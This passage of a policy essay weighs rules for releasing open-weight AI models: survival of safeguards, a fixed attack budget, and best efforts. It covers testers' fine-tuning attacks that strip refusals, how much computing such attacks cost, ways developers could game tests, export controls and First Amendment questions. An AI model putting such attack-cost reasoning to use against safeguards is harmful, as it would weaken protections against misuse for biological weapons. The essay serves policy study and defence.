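A $50,000 budget represents a small, determined group, much weaker than a government but much stronger than a casual individual. On a model with 100 billion weights, it would pay for training on about 60 billion tokens (fragments of text), 200 times as many as in O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack. The regulator should plan for the strongest group likely to publish an altered copy, because everyone else can then download it.

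A regulator has little reason to require that a safeguard cost much more to defeat than an equally dangerous alternative would cost to obtain. If a group could make another published model just as dangerous for $1 million, it would not spend $3 million on the safeguarded one. A safeguard that costs $3 million to defeat would therefore protect the public no better than one that costs a little over $1 million.

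The budget must also rise as computing gets cheaper. If the schedule listed a fixed number of training steps, an attacker would need less money every year to match the test. A limit in dollars avoids this problem for new releases, because the same sum buys the tester more training. But a model published today will still be available in five years, when attackers can do more with the same money. If the price of computing halves every $h$ years and the regulator wants protection for $T$ years, the tester needs

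$$M_{\text{test}} = M_0 \times 2^{T/h}$$

where $M_0$ is the attacker's computing budget. With $50,000, five years and a halving time of two and a half years, the tester should spend $200,000 now. The formula doesn't allow for better attack methods, or for AI assistants that could replace some of the engineers, so the true figure is probably higher.

### Would anyone pass?

If it relied on refusals alone, the laboratory would fail under almost any budget. If it had filtered its pretraining data, it might meet the standard for biology, but no published test is nearly large enough to show whether it would. A regulator that chose a budget of $50,000 today would not know whether it had set a demanding standard or banned the model.

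An independent tester can check the result, which is the budget rule's main advantage over the survival rule. The schedule would set a limit, such as a score on unpublished questions about growing viruses, and require the altered model to keep most of its general ability. Two competent testers could still disagree, because one may think of an attack the other missed.

Developers could game the rule in several ways. They could train the model against the attacks they expect, so the tester must be free to choose new attacks and keep the test questions secret. They could look for a lenient tester, so the regulator should assign testers and pay them from a common fee. They could also publish a model that passes and then release an update that restores the capabilities the test found missing, so the rule should cover later files for the same model.

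A pass could also make people overconfident. Somebody who reads that a model is "certified tamper-resistant" may not realise that the tester had only three months and $200,000 of computing. The certificate should state the budget, the subjects tested and the date, and it should lapse when somebody defeats the safeguard for less than that budget. Governments should also keep other defences, such as the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which Özcan and colleagues want to make more rigorous.

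### Small firms and researchers

An independent test that uses $200,000 of computing would be a minor expense for the laboratory but could bankrupt the firm with twelve employees. In most cases the firm shouldn't need one. If its fine-tuning cost $500, an attacker with $50,000 could have made the same changes, so the original developer's test already covers them. That test would not cover the changes if the firm had trained the model on dangerous material that the tester couldn't obtain, such as unpublished virus research. The regulator could ask the firm to declare that it had not used such material.

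Some proposals protect small firms by exempting them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill based on a framework that covers developers of very large models only if they have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. These limits reflect whether a developer can afford testing rather than how dangerous its model is. A company that spent $300 million and earned little could publish a model like the laboratory's without having any obligations under the framework.

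It would be better to exempt models that can't do much harm. A regulator could use training compute as a simple first filter and test the capabilities only of models above a set threshold. Most small developers would never reach the testing stage.

Start-ups also worry about losing the models they build on. Two days before the industry letter, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on behalf of 179 start-ups that wanted to keep their access to foreign open-weight models. According to AI Central, they said they needed this access to stay in business because the alternatives cost more. The survival rule would eventually take away new domestic models too, while the other two rules would not affect less capable ones.

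Researchers would lose more if the most capable models failed the test and stayed private. The Centre for Future Generations proposes that developers let qualified researchers download these models through verified-access programmes. Biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank already work this way. The Centre also suggests sandboxes, where researchers can experiment with a model without receiving its weights.

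A sandbox would suit someone who studies a model's answers, but testing a new defence usually requires changing the weights. Verified access allows that, though every extra copy increases the chance of a leak. Researchers outside well-known institutions might struggle to qualify, so the programme should judge applicants by their project and security rather than their employer.

### A developer in another country

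The regulator can't stop a foreign developer from publishing. A tester could examine the weights once they were online, which is easier than testing a foreign company's hosted model, but by then people would have copies. The regulator could warn the public and order domestic websites and cloud companies not to offer the model. Such an order would mostly affect law-abiding businesses, as Amodei pointed out.

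The popularity of foreign models weakens any national rule. Hugging Face found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on its site between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones, according to the Manhattan Institute. If a laboratory withheld its model under such a rule and a foreign company published an equally capable one a week later, the rule would have delayed criminals by a week and lost the laboratory some customers.

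The rule prevents much more harm if the laboratory is well ahead of foreign developers. The laboratory should therefore be able to argue that they will soon match its model, since that affects the marginal risk. But a regulator should ask for evidence about actual models, because every developer can claim that somebody abroad is about to catch up.

Export controls can help in some cases. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recalls that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could use two of Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone, which nobody can do with published weights. Dog Shirt Daily's *Off to Cause a Kerfuffle* summarises Khawam's view that controls work better on the supply of computing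 power and on services that help people customise models. Either control could slow a foreign developer, but the small fine-tuning runs that remove refusals use too little computing power for such controls to catch.

Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that this would need the Chinese government's agreement. Amodei thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it would also serve China's interests. The United States is not setting an example. CNA's *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* reports that in August 2026 the White House told companies its voluntary tests would not cover open-weight models. The same day, five Democratic senators asked for a law that would make testing permanent for the most advanced American-made models, but it would not cover developers abroad.

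### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

An American developer could challenge any of these rules under the First Amendment. The survival and budget rules are the most vulnerable because they stop a developer from publishing, and courts are very suspicious of laws that require permission to speak.

The best-known case on publishing software concerns Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student who wrote an encryption program in the 1990s. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* recounts that Bernstein would have had to register as an arms dealer before posting his program online. A federal appeals court ruled for him in 1999 because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case and never issued another.

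Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that model weights differ from source code. A programmer can read source code, but even an expert can't tell what a model will do by reading its billions of weights. The main purpose of weights is to make a computer carry out a task. He accepts that a law could still violate users' rights if it stopped them from using models at all.

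Lawfare, which published Rozenshtein's article, has also published the opposite view, that language models are a form of "pure speech". If courts accepted that view, they would apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to have a compelling reason and to restrict as little speech as possible. Rozenshtein's argument fits the earlier cases better, because the judges who protected source code did so on the grounds that people read it. But no court has settled the question for weights.

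Even if the First Amendment gave weights some protection, a safety rule might survive. In 2001 another federal appeals court accepted that the amendment covered a program for decoding DVDs, but still upheld an order against distributing it. The court applied a more lenient test called intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important purpose unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict much more speech than it needs to.

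Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* applies this test to an early version of California's vetoed SB 1047. It argues that the bill would have passed the test, but that a state might lose if it deliberately set standards that nobody could meet. That is a problem for the survival rule, because legislators would know from the research that nobody could comply. The article also argues that a rule is not unconstitutional merely because it prevents releases until the technology improves. A state that sincerely wanted durable safeguards would therefore have an argument, though a weaker one than for the budget rule.

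In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but still recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to stop a film, and prove that the First Amendment did not protect it.

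Anthropic's draft bill takes a similar approach. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could block a model, and only by asking a federal judge. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. A budget rule could use the same procedure when a model fails a test. The rule should also leave researchers free to publish papers about attacks and defences, because such papers plainly count as speech.

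A smaller problem with the best-efforts rule is that it makes a developer publish an assessment. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech. Requiring developers to report facts, such as the attacks tested and the scores afterwards, would be legally safer than requiring opinions on contested political questions.

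### What best efforts would involve

Under the best-efforts rule, the laboratory would start before pretraining by filtering dangerous biology out of the training data, because filtering has the best evidence and takes few resources. After training, its engineers would attack the finished model and try a range of defences. They could reject TAR because it damages the model and fails under other attacks, provided they recorded that reason. They would then ask how much an altered copy could still help the biology graduate.

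If the altered copy added little to what other models already offer, the laboratory could publish. If it added serious danger, the laboratory would have to compare the risk with the value of openness, and might decide to host the model and give the weights only to verified researchers. The rule needs its final sentence because otherwise the laboratory could test the model, report honestly that it was dangerous, and publish it anyway.

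Some critics see a similar gap in current bills in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would make companies that train the most capable models write risk plans, report incidents and submit to independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The newsletter writer thezvi objects that the bill does not require developers to reduce catastrophic risk below any particular level (*AI #179 Part 2*). He argues that no law can both let everyone publish any open model they like and prevent catastrophes. The bill may change, because one of its two sponsors was reworking it after the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

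The small firm could comply in a few days. It would run a standard test on the model before and after fine-tuning to check whether training on the medical notes had weakened its refusals. For everything else, it would refer to the original developer's assessment.

If the developer abroad sold services in the country, it would owe the same duties as the laboratory. Otherwise it could ignore those duties, although hospitals and banks might still prefer a model with a published assessment.

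A developer could comply with this rule only on paper. It might attack the model half-heartedly, call every useful measure disproportionate, or write its reasons after it has already decided to publish. The regulator can make this harder by requiring the developer to file its record before release. The schedule could also list proven measures that every developer must adopt unless it gives a specific reason not to.

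Publishing the weights makes some of this cheating easier to detect. If a laboratory reports that an altered copy scored 30% on a biology test, an outside team can repeat the attack on the same model. The public report should therefore state the budget and results but omit details that would help a criminal. The regulator and approved testers should receive the full file. Developers should not be allowed to forbid this checking in their licence terms.

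### Rewarding developers who look for problems

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets conditions set in advance. Under the best-efforts rule, a developer that followed the schedule and filed an honest record could receive either complete immunity or a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. A presumption is better while the evidence is so limited, because a listed measure might turn out to be useless. Immunity would then block victims' claims even if the developer had known about the problem, whereas victims could rebut a presumption by proving that the developer knew.

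The Manhattan Institute proposes a different kind of safe harbour. Laboratories want protection from competition law so that they can cooperate on security threats. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations. Sharing the results of attacks would be useful, but a promised release date could pressure the evaluators. The agreement should let a laboratory miss the date without penalty if its model fails the evaluation.

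Developers also need some legal protection for bad test results, because a company that fears lawsuits may choose not to test. American aviation law offers a model. Lawyers can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the cause of an accident in a lawsuit for damages, but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

A legislature could prevent plaintiffs from using a developer's report of a failed test to seek punitive damages. Victims would lose less than they would with a hosted model, because their own expert could repeat the test on the published weights. But they would lose some evidence of what the developer knew, so the protection should last only while the developer acts on the result. A developer that discovered a serious danger and published the model unchanged should not be protected.

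### Keeping the schedule current

Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, objects that a regulatory regime for AI would be "obsolete 48 hours after" it got through the approval process, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. He is right about a statute that names particular defences. The general duties in the best-efforts rule would age much more slowly, so only the schedule would need frequent changes.

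An expert body could review the schedule every six months. It might add a defence only after two independent teams had confirmed the inventor's results on large models, and suspend one within days of a convincing attack. If nobody renewed the schedule for a year, it should lapse, leaving the general duty in place, so that developers did not have to use defences that no longer worked.

Courts and regulators should judge each release by the schedule in force on the day of release. It would be unfair to punish a developer for failing to anticipate a discovery made six months later. But a new version of the model is a new release, so the developer must review its choices again.

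### Which demands have evidence behind them?

| Demand | Does the evidence support it now? |
|---|---|
| Safeguards that survive all fine-tuning | No. No known refusal training does this. |
| Tamper-resistant training for every covered model | No. The methods have failed retests, damaged the model or had too little independent testing. |
| Filtering dangerous biology from pretraining data | Yes, for those who pretrain covered models, though larger independent tests could change this. |
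| Filtering out hacking knowledge | No. It would probably remove too much ordinary programming knowledge. |
| Independent fine-tuning attacks before release | Yes. Testers can measure the danger even if no defence works. |
| A fixed attack budget as a condition of release | Not yet. Nobody knows which models would pass a realistic one. |
| Delaying or restricting a model that remains very dangerous | Yes, if tests of an altered copy show a serious added risk. |

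The best-efforts rule could supply the evidence that the budget rule lacks. If large developers had to report how their models fared against a common set of attacks, a regulator would know within a few releases how much attack effort filtered models can withstand. It could then base the budget rule's pass mark on those results.
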